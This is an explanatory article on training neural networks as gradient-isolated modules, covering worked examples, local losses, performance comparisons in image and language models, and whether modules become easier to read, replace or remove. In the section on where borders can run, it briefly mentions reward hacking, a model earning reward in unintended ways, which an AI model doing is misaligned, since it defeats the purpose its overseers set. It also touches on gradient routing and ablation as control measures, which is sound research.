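# Confining credit assignment to modules in machine learning: effects on interpretability, control and performance

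## What does it mean to confine credit assignment to a module?

Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each part of a system contributed to a result, so that a learner can adjust each part. A chess player who loses after forty moves faces this problem, because the final position does not show which moves caused the loss. The problem is larger in machine learning. A modern language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, and a great many of them contribute to every word it produces.

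The usual way to assign credit is to measure one error at the final output and send it back through the entire system. Researchers can instead divide the system into modules and stop the error signal at their borders, so that each module learns from its own signal. They have tried this to save memory, train faster and imitate the brain. Some also expect the modules to be easier for people to understand, correct, remove or contain.

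### Loss, gradient and backpropagation

A neural network is in effect a long formula, and training searches for parameter values that give a low *loss*, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired output. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the classic account of the standard training method, used half the squared difference between the two. The *gradient* gives how fast the loss changes, and in which direction, as each parameter increases. If the gradient for a parameter is −18, a tiny increase in that parameter lowers the loss by about 18 times the increase. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats.

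*Backpropagation* is the algorithm that computes these gradients. In the forward pass, each layer computes its output from the output of the layer before. The backward pass starts from the error at the final output and works back towards the input, multiplying at each layer by how strongly that layer's output responds to its input (the chain rule of calculus). The result shows, for each layer, how the final loss would change if that layer's output changed slightly. Training all parts together in this way, on the error of the final output, is called *end-to-end training*.

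A network trained end to end is hard to interpret because, as Rumelhart and colleagues noted, the training data give the desired states of the output units, but the states of the hidden units are "not specified by the task". The training procedure determines what the hidden units represent, and sometimes a person can recognise the result. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian. Of the six hidden units that encoded people, one came to separate the English from the Italians, another tracked generation and another tracked the branch of the family, although the researchers had not specified these distinctions. End-to-end training can therefore produce interpretable parts, but it does not guarantee them.

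### Having parts, and training them apart

A *module* is a part of a learned system with its own parameters and a defined input and output. The *interface* is whatever one module passes to the next, such as a vector of several thousand unlabelled numbers, a list of concepts, or a sentence.

A system with a modular architecture is divided into modules, but it often lacks modular training, in which each module learns from its own signal. For example, engineers can design a driving system as a perception module followed by a planning module and still train the two end to end, so that steering errors change the perception module too.

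Training modules separately does not make them meaningful either. In their survey *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation*, Duan and Príncipe (2021) use "module" to mean any number of consecutive layers. In *Putting An End to End-to-End*, Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019) split a standard image network by depth into three such modules and trained each in isolation. None of the three has a function that one could name in advance.

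### Two modules, worked by hand

The smallest system with an interface has two parameters. Module 1 computes $h = a \cdot x$ and module 2 computes $b \cdot h$. Suppose the input is $x = 2$, the target is 6, and training starts at $a = 0.5$ and $b = 3$. Module 1 passes $h = 1$ to module 2, which outputs 3, so the loss is ½(3 − 6)² = 4.5.

Backpropagation starts from the error at the output, 3 − 6 = −3. The output changes three times as fast as $h$, because $b = 3$, so the gradient on $h$ is −9. $h$ changes twice as fast as $a$, so the gradient on $a$ is −18. The gradient for module 1 is computed through module 2, so it depends on the current value of $b$. If $b$ were −3, the gradient on $a$ would be +54, and training would decrease $a$ instead of increasing it.

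We now place a *stop-gradient* at the interface. It passes $h$ forward unchanged but blocks the gradient on the way back. Module 1 then needs another training signal, so we give it a *local loss*, an error measure of its own, with a target of 1.5 for $h$. The gradient on $a$ no longer depends on $b$ and becomes (1 − 1.5) × 2 = −1. Module 2 still learns from the final error.

The two procedures also reach different solutions. With end-to-end training, any pair with $a \cdot b = 3$ gives the right answer, so nothing determines what $h$ means. Small steps from the start above lead to an $h$ of about 1.93, while small steps from the swapped values, $a = 3$ and $b = 0.5$, lead to an $h$ near 6.22, although both systems answer 6. With the local target, $h$ settles at 1.5 and $b$ at 4 from either start.

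It is tempting to credit the stop-gradient for this. Two further variants show otherwise:

| Training of the two modules | First gradient on $a$ | Final $h$ | Final $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| End to end | −18 | about 1.93, depending on the start | about 3.11 |
| Stop-gradient, no local target | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Stop-gradient and local target | −1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Local target, no stop-gradient | −19 | 1.5 | 4 |

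With only a stop-gradient, module 1 has no training signal, and module 2 adapts to whatever module 1 outputs. If we instead add a local target to the final loss without a stop-gradient, $h$ still reaches 1.5. So in this example the target determines what $h$ represents, and the stop-gradient does not affect the end result.

Blocking the gradient starts to matter when the two losses conflict. Suppose $b$ is fixed at 3. The final loss is then lowest at $h = 2$ and the local loss at $h = 1.5$. If the final loss's gradient reaches $h$, training settles at $h = 1.95$, and anyone who interprets $h$ as "the quantity that should be 1.5" is mistaken. If a stop-gradient blocks it, $h$ stays at 1.5 and keeps its stated meaning, but the output is only 4.5, which misses its target.

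### The general form

*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the scheme to train language models of up to two billion parameters. It describes the scheme for a network of many modules as follows.

$$h_k = f_k(\mathrm{sg}[h_{k-1}];\ \theta_k), \qquad h_0 = x$$

Here $h_k$ is the output of module $k$, $\theta_k$ stands for its parameters and sg is the stop-gradient. Designers seldom know a correct value for each of the thousands of numbers in $h_k$, as the example did with its 1.5. Instead they attach an *auxiliary head*, a small network $\phi_k$ with a final linear map $W_k$ (the "readout"), which tries to predict the system's final target $y$ directly from $h_k$:

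$$z_k = W_k\,\phi_k(h_k), \qquad \ell_k = \mathcal{L}(z_k, y)$$

The local loss $\ell_k$ updates only module $k$ and its head. Designers usually discard the heads after training. *Gradient isolation* means that no gradient passes between modules. *Local learning* is training a network as gradient-isolated modules, each with its own local loss.

Yin and colleagues set the two gradients that can reach $h_k$ side by side:

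$$\text{end to end: } M_k^\top W^\top \delta \qquad\qquad \text{local: } J_k^\top W_k^\top \delta_k$$

Each product, read from right to left, starts with the error of a prediction and carries it back through a readout, then along a path to the module. In end-to-end training, the error is that of the final output, and the path $M_k$ runs through every deeper module. In local learning, the error is that of the module's own head, and the path $J_k$ runs only through that head. *SOLO* changes one factor, the readout, by having every head predict through a read-only copy of the last module's readout, taken from the previous training step. The copy carries information from the last module to all the others even though no gradient crosses a border between modules, so isolating gradients does not by itself isolate information.

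A trainable auxiliary head does not force a module's output to represent a named concept. Suppose module 1 of the worked example has a trainable head $w$, and $w \cdot h$ must equal 6. Any pair with $a \cdot w = 3$ fits, so $h$ is as free as it was in end-to-end training. The head does require that a small network be able to extract the answer from $h$, so the answer must be available early.

Duan and Príncipe group other local losses as "proxy objectives" and find that most encourage separability, meaning that examples of different classes should be far apart in the module's output or an auxiliary classifier should be able to tell them apart. Löwe and colleagues use no labels. They train modules to use the encoding of one image patch to pick out the patch below it from a set that includes random others. This favours encoding what neighbouring patches share, such as the object or the lighting.

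Whether a local loss is harmless to the whole depends on what it leaves possible downstream. Duan and Príncipe make this precise. The acceptable settings of module 1 are those for which *some* setting of module 2 reaches the lowest overall loss:

$$\Theta_1^\star = \{\theta_1 : \exists\,\theta_2 \text{ such that } (\theta_1, \theta_2) \text{ minimises } L\}$$

In the worked example, every $a$ except zero belongs to this set, so a target of 1.5 does no harm, and neither would a target of 7. In a real network, we cannot assume that almost any target is harmless. One proof the survey describes shows that minimising a suitable proxy gives a result inside the set, but only for a network split into two modules, the second of which is a single linear layer. More modules require stronger assumptions. The guarantee also applies only at the minimum, so a module too small to get near it may improve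 on its local loss without helping the system.

### Where the border can run

One formula covers most of the ways to confine credit. Let the sum run over training examples $n$ and loss terms $\ell$, let $\alpha$ be the step size, and let $m_i$ be a switch that is either 0 or 1:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \alpha \sum_{n,\ \ell} m_i(n, \ell)\, \frac{\partial \ell(n)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

End-to-end training updates every block using a single loss at the output. In local learning, a block's position in the network determines which loss updates it, so block $i$ is updated only by its own loss.

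The switches can also depend on the type of data. In *gradient routing*, designers choose which parameters the gradient from each piece of training data may update. For instance, they can let texts on a dangerous subject change only one small region of a network. They can then try *ablation*, which means switching off or deleting that region.

The border can also run through time, or between kinds of reward. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries a state from each step to the next, so in principle an early state should receive credit for everything that follows. *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2016) explains that in practice engineers backpropagate through a limited number of steps and set the gradient from beyond that horizon to zero, which limits how distant a connection the network can learn. In systems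 that learn from rewards, a reward for a final answer might similarly adjust how a model writes the answer but not how it writes the reasoning before it. Designers usually do this to prevent *reward hacking*, which is earning high reward in a way they did not intend. Unlike a border between blocks, a border in time usually has the same parameters on both sides, so an update made for one step can change behaviour at another.

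### Origins

Training one layer at a time was once a way to get deep networks to work at all, as a first stage before training all the layers together. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, trained a first layer to model images of handwritten digits, froze it, and used its output as data for the next layer. After training the layers this way, they fine-tuned the weights of the whole network. It misclassified 1.25% of 10,000 test digits, against 1.5% for the best backpropagation networks not handcrafted for the task. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, attributed the method's success to training layer by layer, using an unsupervised objective that preserves information about the input, and fine-tuning everything on the real goal at the end. *Representation Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep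 Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, explains that "greedy layer-wise pretraining" is called greedy because it optimises each piece independently, and pretraining because joint training should follow. The same chapter notes that fully connected deep networks no longer need it.

A decade later, Jaderberg and colleagues observed that backpropagation makes modules wait for one another. Under *update locking*, a module cannot update until all the modules that depend on it have run forward, and under *backwards locking* it must also wait for their backward pass. (Yin and colleagues, like many later authors, call the whole delay update locking.) Jaderberg and colleagues proposed using a small model at the interface to predict, from $h$, the gradient that will eventually come back. The module can update at once with this *synthetic gradient*, and when the true gradient arrives, it is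 used to correct the predictor. In the worked example, the predictor would learn to return −9 for $h = 1$, and $a$ would receive its −18 without delay. Synthetic gradients remove the wait, but module 1 is still trained to improve the final output. Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces*, found "drastically different layer-wise representations" in networks trained this way, though different representations are not necessarily easier to interpret.

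### The hopes

Much current work on local learning is not meant to make networks understandable. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) lists the practical benefits of local learning as less communication between layers, parallel updates and possibly lower energy use on suitable hardware. *NeuroTrain* (2026), a survey of networks that compute with brain-like spikes, treats locality as a constraint on which information an update may use, and explicitly makes no claim to strict biological realism.

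The hope that modular training will make systems easier to oversee comes from software engineering, where programmers divide a large program so that they can study or rewrite one piece without touching the others. Duan and Príncipe apply this idea to machine learning. They argue that end-to-end training turns models into "black boxes" that are hard to debug, whereas modular training allows "greater modularity and transparency" and gives the user direct control over hidden representations. This argument combines several claims, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

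To *read* a part, people need interface values whose meanings match their labels. To *test* it, they need a standard of success that applies without the rest of the system. The survey offers some support for such testing, since the value of a local loss on new data can serve as an estimate of how useful a trained module will be for a new task, although rigorous comparisons with other estimators were still lacking. To *replace* a part, engineers need an interface that stays the same from one training run to the next. The two end-to-end systems in the worked example don't have one. Both answer 6, but joining module 1 of the second to module 2 of the first gives about 19.4. If both runs had used the local target, the swap would have changed nothing. *Removing* a part is the most demanding, because the capability has to disappear along with the module and everything else has to keep working.

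The survey offers little on legibility beyond the argument itself. Its evidence concerns accuracy and proofs of optimality, and it acknowledges that "little is known" about the representations that modular training produces. In 2006, Hinton and colleagues similarly claimed that their model made its deep hidden layers easy to interpret. The layers were easy to interpret because this type of model could run backwards and draw the image that a hidden state represented, not because it was trained layer by layer. Joint fine-tuning had also followed the layer-by-layer training.

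*SOLO* comes closer to a direct test. In a model of 1.3 billion parameters divided into four blocks, predictions read off after the earlier blocks agreed with the model's final prediction 71–75% of the time, compared with 16–51% for intermediate layers of a conventionally trained model, read through that model's own final readout. The comparison favours the blocks, because their heads were trained to make these predictions. In a more informative variant, Yin and colleagues kept the stop-gradients but gave every head a frozen readout from a conventionally trained model. The blocks' outputs were then no longer directly decodable. Gradients were still blocked between the blocks, so the difference must come from the readout that the blocks shared.

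## How much performance is lost when no gradient crosses between blocks?

Little performance is lost with two blocks and a well-designed local loss. In the best recent experiments, language models of up to two billion parameters were about 3% worse at predicting text than the same models trained end to end. With four blocks, the gap was between 6% and 11%. Cruder schemes do far worse: splitting one image network into sixteen blocks and training each to classify on its own more than tripled the error rate. The drop in performance depends mainly on the number of borders between blocks and on what each local loss rewards.

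### Image networks

Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, showed that layer-by-layer training could handle ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, without a joint training stage at the end. They attached a small auxiliary classifier to the first layer, trained the two together, froze the layer and repeated this with the next one. VGG-11, a standard 11-layer network, reached 67.6% accuracy this way and 67.9% when trained end to end. In a simpler eight-layer design, accuracy rose from 58.1% with linear auxiliary classifiers to 69.7% with classifiers that had two extra layers. Much deeper networks trained end to end were already doing better (ResNet-152 reached 78.3%), and Belilovsky and colleagues left networks of that depth for later work.

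Löwe and colleagues found no clear drop in accuracy when they trained three isolated modules without labels to match neighbouring patches of an image. On STL-10, an image set with few labels and many unlabelled pictures, a linear classifier on top of the modules reached 81.9%, against 80.5% when they trained the network end to end with the same kind of loss. The end-to-end figure had a standard deviation of 3.1 points over four runs, so the results are best treated as a tie. The choice of loss also mattered. When they trained the isolated modules on the labels, accuracy was 65.2%, against 71.4% for end-to-end training on labels.

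*Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2021) measured how the loss of accuracy grows with the number of blocks. The experiments used ResNet-32, a 32-layer network, and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. The table gives the share of test images that the trained network misclassified.

| Local loss | 1 block (end to end) | 2 blocks | 4 blocks | 8 blocks | 16 blocks |
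|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the image | 7.37% | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |
| InfoPro | – | 7.76% | 8.58% | 11.13% | 12.75% |

InfoPro is a local loss that also rewards a block for preserving information about the image. It recovered most of the lost performance when the network was split into two or four blocks, and about two thirds of it with sixteen. On ImageNet, a ResNet-101 trained with this loss in two blocks had an error of 21.85%, slightly below the 22.03% of end-to-end training, and needed 39% less memory.

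### Why isolated blocks do worse

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the networks from the first row of the table. They trained a linear classifier on the output of every layer to test how easily it could identify the image's class. The output of the first isolated block was much easier to classify than the output of the same layers in the end-to-end network. But the later blocks added little, while the end-to-end network kept improving and ended with outputs that were easier to classify.

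They then trained a new convolutional network on each layer's output to estimate how much information about the class it still contained in any form. This amount stayed constant across all layers of the end-to-end network but dropped within the first few blocks of the isolated network. A local loss that rewards immediate classification favours features that the small auxiliary head can use at once, and later blocks cannot recover information that an earlier block has discarded.

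Suppose, for example, that the input consists of three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label is 1 when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1, and $c$ is a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time. The first module can pass on only two of the three bits, and its auxiliary head is linear. Neither $a$ nor $b$ predicts the label by itself, and a linear head gains nothing from having both, so the local loss is lowest when the module keeps $c$. The second module could have computed the label exactly from $a$ and $b$, but without both it can be right at most 90% of the time.

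InfoPro works against this by adding a second task to each local loss:

$$\ell_k = \lambda_1\, R(x \mid h_k) + \lambda_2\, C(y \mid h_k)$$

Here $C$ is the usual classification loss of the auxiliary head, and $R$ is a small decoder's error in reconstructing the original image $x$ from the block's output $h_k$. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the two losses. Setting $\lambda_1 = 0$ gives ordinary greedy training. Wang and colleagues found that the early blocks did best with little weight on classification and the later blocks with more, which fits their explanation that a block with many successors should preserve information that later blocks might need.

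Keeping information is not the only thing that later layers do for earlier ones. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that lower layers learn the wrong features when they train alone, and that training the higher layers alongside them puts this right. In their example, a network has to learn a function with a simple part, $s = x_1^4 + 2x_2^4$, and a complex part that builds on it:

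$$s + 0.1\,(s + x_3^2)^2$$

Ideally, the lower layers compute $s$ and the higher layers reuse it inside the square. But lower layers that train alone have to fit the entire function, including the part that is too complex for them, and may learn $(x_1^2 + \sqrt{0.1}\,x_3^2)^2 + 2x_2^4$. This fits the total better, but it mixes $x_3$ into a feature that should not contain it, and every later layer builds on the mistake. When all the layers train together, the higher layers gradually learn the complex part. This removes it from the remaining error, so the lower layers stop fitting it.

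Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate the effect with AlexNet, an early image network. They trained its first layer alone for 80 epochs (passes through the data), until its visual features stopped improving. When they then trained all the layers together, the first layer's features began to improve again. They also prove that jointly trained networks can efficiently learn a certain class of functions built up in this way, and that several shallow methods cannot. They do not prove that layer-by-layer training cannot learn these functions efficiently, but say they know of no way to make it work.

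A third account starts from the directions of the updates. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Local Learning with Successive Gradient Reconciliation*, analyse two layers that train at the same time on local losses $L_1$ and $L_2$. (The "interpretable" in the title describes the method, not the blocks it produces.) Under standard assumptions about the smoothness and shape of the loss, they show that after each step

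$$L_2^{\text{new}} - L_2^\star \;\le\; (1 - \alpha\mu)\,(L_2 - L_2^\star) + \alpha\,\lVert \epsilon \rVert^2, \qquad \epsilon = \nabla_{\theta_1} L_2 - \nabla_{\theta_1} L_1$$

where $L_2^\star$ is the lowest possible final loss, $\alpha$ is half the step size of the first layer and $\mu$ is a constant that depends on the loss. The first term on the right shrinks the remaining error at every step. The second can cancel this progress, and it grows with $\epsilon$, the difference between the update that the final loss would have given the first layer and the update that its own loss gave it. End-to-end training makes $\epsilon$ zero by definition. In the two-parameter example of the previous section, $\epsilon$ was −18 − (−1) = −17 at the first step, but it fell to zero as $h$ approached 1.5 and $b$ approached 4, so the disagreement did no lasting harm. In a large network nothing ensures that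 it will fade. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large $\epsilon$ removes the guarantee of progress without proving that training will fail.

Yang and colleagues reduce the disagreement without passing gradients between layers. Each layer stores the gradient on its output, and the next layer is penalized when the gradient on its input differs from the stored one. The later layer thus adapts to the earlier one, the reverse of backpropagation.

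*BackLink* (Guo, Eltawil and colleagues, 2022) tested whether restoring part of the missing error signal improves accuracy, by letting each block's error travel a few layers back into the block before it. With ResNet-32 split into four blocks and linear auxiliary classifiers, the error rate on CIFAR-10 was 15.02% under full isolation, 10.63% when the signal could travel four layers (the length of a block at this split), and 7.51% with end-to-end training. With stronger, convolutional classifiers, the corresponding rates were 10.61%, 7.55% and 6.94%. Passing error only between neighbouring blocks therefore recovered more than half of the lost accuracy with linear classifiers and over 80% with convolutional ones. The experiment cannot separate the three accounts of the loss, because a returning error signal would preserve information, correct features and align updates all at once.

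### Language models of up to 400 million parameters

Language modeling is a harder test than image classification because the model must assign a probability to each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), rather than choose among ten or a thousand classes. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured in *nats*. *Perplexity* is $e$ raised to the power of this loss, so lower is better. A small increase in loss raises perplexity by about the same fraction. For example, a loss that is 0.027 nats higher multiplies perplexity by $e^{0.027} \approx 1.027$, an increase of about 2.7%.

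In *Parallel Training of Deep Networks with Local Updates*, Laskin, Metz and colleagues (2020) ran early tests on a four-layer Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with 6 million parameters. Given enough processors, local training reached an easy target in about a quarter of the sequential computation that backpropagation needed. On the same amount of data, the best loss was 3.62 for backpropagation, 3.73 for local training with two blocks, and 3.76 when every layer was its own block. It was 3.66 when neighbouring blocks shared a layer, which let some error pass between them. This agrees with what Guo and colleagues later found in image networks.

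Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) studied this question in models of about 125 and 400 million parameters in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*. They divided each model into one, two or four blocks of equal depth and trained it on 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using a given amount of computation well. This was 2.7 billion tokens for the smaller model and 7.5 billion for the larger.

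The experiments compared three designs for the auxiliary heads. The simplest head was a small feed-forward network that predicted the next token. A stronger head put a full Transformer layer before this network, so the head could also combine information from different positions in the text. In the third design, the head on the first block also had to predict the token after next. The table gives the increase in loss over end-to-end training, with the increase in perplexity in brackets.

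| Auxiliary design | 2 blocks, 125M | 2 blocks, 400M | 4 blocks, 125M | 4 blocks, 400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward head | 0.046 (4.7%) | 0.041 (4.2%) | 0.132 (14.1%) | 0.112 (11.9%) |
| Transformer head | 0.028 (2.8%) | 0.032 (3.3%) | 0.078 (8.1%) | 0.075 (7.8%) |
| Transformer head, two tokens ahead at first block | 0.017 (1.7%) | 0.027 (2.7%) | 0.074 (7.7%) | 0.062 (6.4%) |

Going from two blocks to four more than doubled the gap in every case. The stronger head recovered between 22% and 41% of the gap. Moon and colleagues ran each configuration once, but two runs happened to have identical settings and differed by about 0.0025 nats, so most of the differences in the table are well above the noise.

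In the four-block models, all four blocks had nearly the same loss throughout training. The first block, with a quarter of the layers, already predicted the next token nearly as well as the complete model, and the later blocks barely improved on what they received. Moon and colleagues call this problem *representation myopia*, meaning that each block learns to make its own predictions but does little to produce representations useful to later blocks. A stronger head lowered all four losses but left them close together. They note that this pattern is consistent with lost information but does not directly demonstrate it.

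Myopia also bears on whether isolated blocks will be easier to understand. A system is easier to understand when its parts do different jobs, but these four blocks all did the same job, each slightly better than the one before.

If myopia is the problem, training blocks to predict further ahead might help. Predicting two tokens ahead helped at the first border. But when Moon and colleagues trained every auxiliary head this way in the four-block model of 400 million parameters, the gap grew to 0.086 nats, from 0.075 with plain next-token prediction. They argue that information about the more distant future is useful when many layers remain to use it, but that near the end of the network it competes with the immediate task, and too few layers remain to make up for that.

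They also tried the type of loss that had worked well for Löwe and colleagues on images, but it failed. They trained the first block of a 125-million-parameter model to pick out its own output at a later position in the text from a set of decoys. When the decoys came from the same passage, the block could solve the task from position alone, because a Transformer's internal vectors encode each token's position. The block's local loss fell to about 0.28 nats, compared with 8.3 for guessing, but the complete model's loss stayed above 7, compared with 2.77 for end-to-end training.

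Moon and colleagues then took the decoys from the same position in other texts and added next-token prediction to the local loss. The block succeeded at its local task by recognising which document it was reading. The model did learn, but its single border raised the loss by 0.154 nats, a larger increase than the weakest head had shown with three borders. A block can therefore have an excellent local loss and still be useless to the system, which is a problem for testing a module by its own loss alone.

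### SOLO: isolated gradients, shared readout

Yin and colleagues trained larger models, with 340 million, 1.3 billion and 2 billion parameters, and changed a different part of the auxiliary head. They start from the two products in the previous section, which give the gradient that reaches block $k$ in end-to-end training and in local learning. Apart from a scale factor, the local gradient minus the end-to-end gradient is exactly the sum of three terms.

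The readout term, $J_k^\top (W_k - W)^\top \delta_k$, arises because the head turns its vector into token scores with its own matrix $W_k$, not the final matrix $W$. The residual term, $J_k^\top W^\top (\delta_k - \delta)$, arises because the head makes different errors from the complete model. The path term, $(J_k - M_k)^\top W^\top \delta$, arises because the head has only two layers in place of the network's remaining layers, of which there may be eighteen. Errors and paths depend on the current example, so a block would have to wait for all the deeper blocks to obtain the true ones. SOLO (shared-output local learning) gives every head the previous step's copy of $W$. Because $W$ is a parameter that changes slowly, this copy removes most of the readout term, but it leaves the other two.

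Sharing brought the local gradients closer to the true ones. In a model with 40 million parameters, Yin and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The cosine was 0.32 when each head had a fixed random readout, 0.52 when each head learned its own, and 0.70 with the shared copy.

Further experiments show that the heads work better when they share a set of coordinates. When every head used the final readout but in a differently rotated coordinate system for each block, perplexity rose from 76.2 to 89.4 with linear heads, even though the rotated readouts contained the same information. Sharing coordinates helped even when the readout had no useful content. Perplexity was poor when all the heads shared one random matrix, at 104.4, but much worse when each head had its own, at 116.4. Shared coordinates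 help because each block of a Transformer adds its result to the vector it received, and so inherits the coordinates of the blocks before it. If every head reads the vector in different coordinates, each block has to use some of its capacity to convert between them.

The benefit is specific to large vocabularies. On image sets with 10 to 1,000 classes, Yin and colleagues found no consistent advantage over private readouts.

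The table gives perplexity on WikiText, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, after training on 15 billion tokens. The numbers in brackets are the increases over end-to-end training.

| Training | 340M | 1.3B | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End to end | 28.04 | 21.61 | 20.93 |
| SOLO, 2 blocks | 29.05 (3.6%) | 22.29 (3.1%) | 21.57 (3.1%) |
| SOLO, 4 blocks | 31.19 (11.2%) | 23.59 (9.2%) | 22.21 (6.1%) |

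The gap for two blocks at 1.3 billion parameters was 5.2% with private readouts, so sharing closed about two fifths of it. With two blocks, average accuracy on six tests of language understanding and common sense stayed within half a point of end-to-end training, and with four it stayed within 0.9 points. The gap formed during the first 2 billion tokens and then stayed roughly level, which suggests that the handicap from isolation does not build up over a run.

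The shared readout also makes the intermediate blocks readable, but only in the sense that their output can be turned into a prediction. The 71–75% agreement reported in the previous section is with the final prediction of the conventionally trained model. After its first block of six layers, the 1.3-billion-parameter SOLO model already had a WikiText perplexity of 28.20, about the same as the complete 340-million-parameter model trained end to end. The next three blocks lowered this to 24.83, 24.17 and 23.59. Most of the performance comes from the early layers, much as Moon and colleagues observed, though here the later blocks noticeably improve it.

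A stricter test skips the trained heads and applies the model's final readout directly to the output of each block. Yin and colleagues did this with their 40-million-parameter models and compared the predictions with those of a conventional model read in the same way at the same depth. Models trained with SOLO agreed with the conventional model about 60–75% of the time from the first block on. Models with private readouts agreed only about 10–25% of the time until the last block, which again suggests that the higher agreement comes from the shared readout and not from the isolated gradients. The test shows each block's current prediction of the next word, but not how the block computed it.

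### The two studies on one scale

The best two-block result of Moon and colleagues at 400 million parameters is a perplexity gap of 2.7%, and SOLO's at 2 billion is 3.1%. These figures are not quite in the same unit, because Yin and colleagues report WikiText perplexity per word. Many words consist of several tokens, so the same model looks worse per word than per token. The perplexity they recorded on held-out text during training is closer to the measure Moon and colleagues used. After the first 2 billion tokens, the gap in this measure was between 2.9% and 3.3% for two blocks at 340 million parameters, and between 7.9% and 9.1% for four. At a similar size, Moon and colleagues found gaps of 2.7% and 6.4% with their best design. This agreement is reassuring because the two groups used different texts, heads and amounts of data.

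Yin and colleagues report that the two-block gap shrinks as models grow, from 3.6% at 340 million parameters to 3.1% at 2 billion. But Moon and colleagues found that it grew with model size for two of the three designs, including the best, where it rose from 0.017 to 0.027 nats, a change well above the noise in their experiments. With four blocks, both groups found that the gap shrinks as models grow.

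The training budgets make the trend in SOLO hard to interpret. Yin and colleagues trained every model on the same 15 billion tokens, which is about 44 tokens per parameter for the smallest model but only 7.5 for the largest. At the ratio Moon and colleagues used, a 2-billion-parameter model would need about 40 billion. The largest end-to-end model seems to have had too little data. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its perplexity was 22.7, worse than the 20.0 of the 1.3-billion-parameter model. SOLO's two-block models scored 22.8 at the smaller of these sizes and 23.0 at the larger, so the gap narrowed from 2.8 to 0.3 almost entirely because the end-to-end baseline got worse. We don't yet know whether isolation reduces performance less in large models trained on enough text, and nobody has published a comparison at the scale of commercial models.

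Two other recent methods cannot answer this question because they change the task. *DiffusionBlocks* (Shing, Koyama and Akiba, 2025) treats the layers of a network as successive steps of a diffusion process, which produces data by gradually removing noise. Each block learns to remove a certain amount of noise, independently of the other blocks. The resulting language model no longer assigns probabilities to text in the usual way, so it has no loss to compare with that of an end-to-end model. LoPT (Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies local learning only after ordinary pretraining. According to Moon and colleagues, the last block learns the new task while the lower blocks learn to reconstruct the model's input vectors. This works because pretraining has already given those vectors a meaning. In a model that starts from random values, the lower blocks would learn to reconstruct noise.

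### What the lost performance buys

Most of these researchers accept a small loss in quality in exchange for training that needs fewer resources or is more flexible. Backpropagation must keep every layer's intermediate results in memory until the gradient comes back, whereas an isolated block can discard its own as soon as it has updated. Moon and colleagues found that, for the 400-million-parameter model split into four blocks, the peak memory a processor needs fell from 29.2 GiB to between 14.5 and 15.8 GiB when it trained a single block. Traffic between processors also halves, because they send results forward but no gradients back.

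Training the blocks one at a time reduces memory use further but lowers accuracy a little more. Löwe and colleagues cut memory use from 7.0 to 2.5 GB this way, and accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.8%. They suspect that later modules overfit when they never see the noisy early outputs of the modules below.

The auxiliary heads add computation, and they add a considerable amount in language models because each head must score every token in the vocabulary. With four blocks, the Transformer heads of Moon and colleagues added 78% to the computation of training at 125 million parameters and 39% at 400 million. Their best design added 97% and 48% at the same sizes. SOLO's heads added 11–13% with two blocks, and 38% with four blocks at 340 million parameters.

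Whether training becomes faster depends on the hardware. Yin and colleagues split a 96-layer model of 1.2 billion parameters across eight processors and fed it each batch of text in small portions. In conventional training, the first processor must store the intermediate results of eight portions while it waits for gradients. A SOLO block stores those of only one, which reduced peak memory for these results from 17.4 to 2.5 GB. The freed memory allowed larger portions, and throughput reached 1.44 times the best that conventional training achieved with the same split. The advantage is greatest over slow connections. In a test with two processors, reducing the link to 1 gigabit per second slowed conventional training by 51% and SOLO by 1.2%. But on shallower models like those they actually pretrained, SOLO ran at only 0.72 to 0.91 times the conventional speed when the portions were the same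 size.

Engineers can also save memory without isolating blocks, by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when the gradient arrives. This leaves the trained model unchanged. In the eight-processor test, it reduced peak memory to 2.1 GB, slightly below SOLO's, and ran at about three quarters of the conventional speed. In a similar comparison by Wang and colleagues on a 110-layer image network, recomputation saved 58% of the memory, took about 30% more computing time and lost no accuracy. InfoPro with three blocks saved 55%, took 7.5% more time and raised the error rate from 6.50% to 6.74%.

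Both language-model studies compare models trained on the same number of tokens rather than with the same amount of computation. With the computation that Moon and colleagues used for their best four-block model of 400 million parameters, they could have trained the end-to-end model on nearly 50% more text. At equal computation, the quality gap would therefore probably be larger than the 6.4% in the table.

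## Do human concepts stay readable when the part that predicts them is trained alone?

The concepts stay only partly readable. If no gradient from the final task reaches the part that predicts them, training on the task cannot reshape them. But a predicted concept is usually a number between 0 and 1, and that number can carry more information than its label suggests. Training this part alone can also lower accuracy, especially when the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs.

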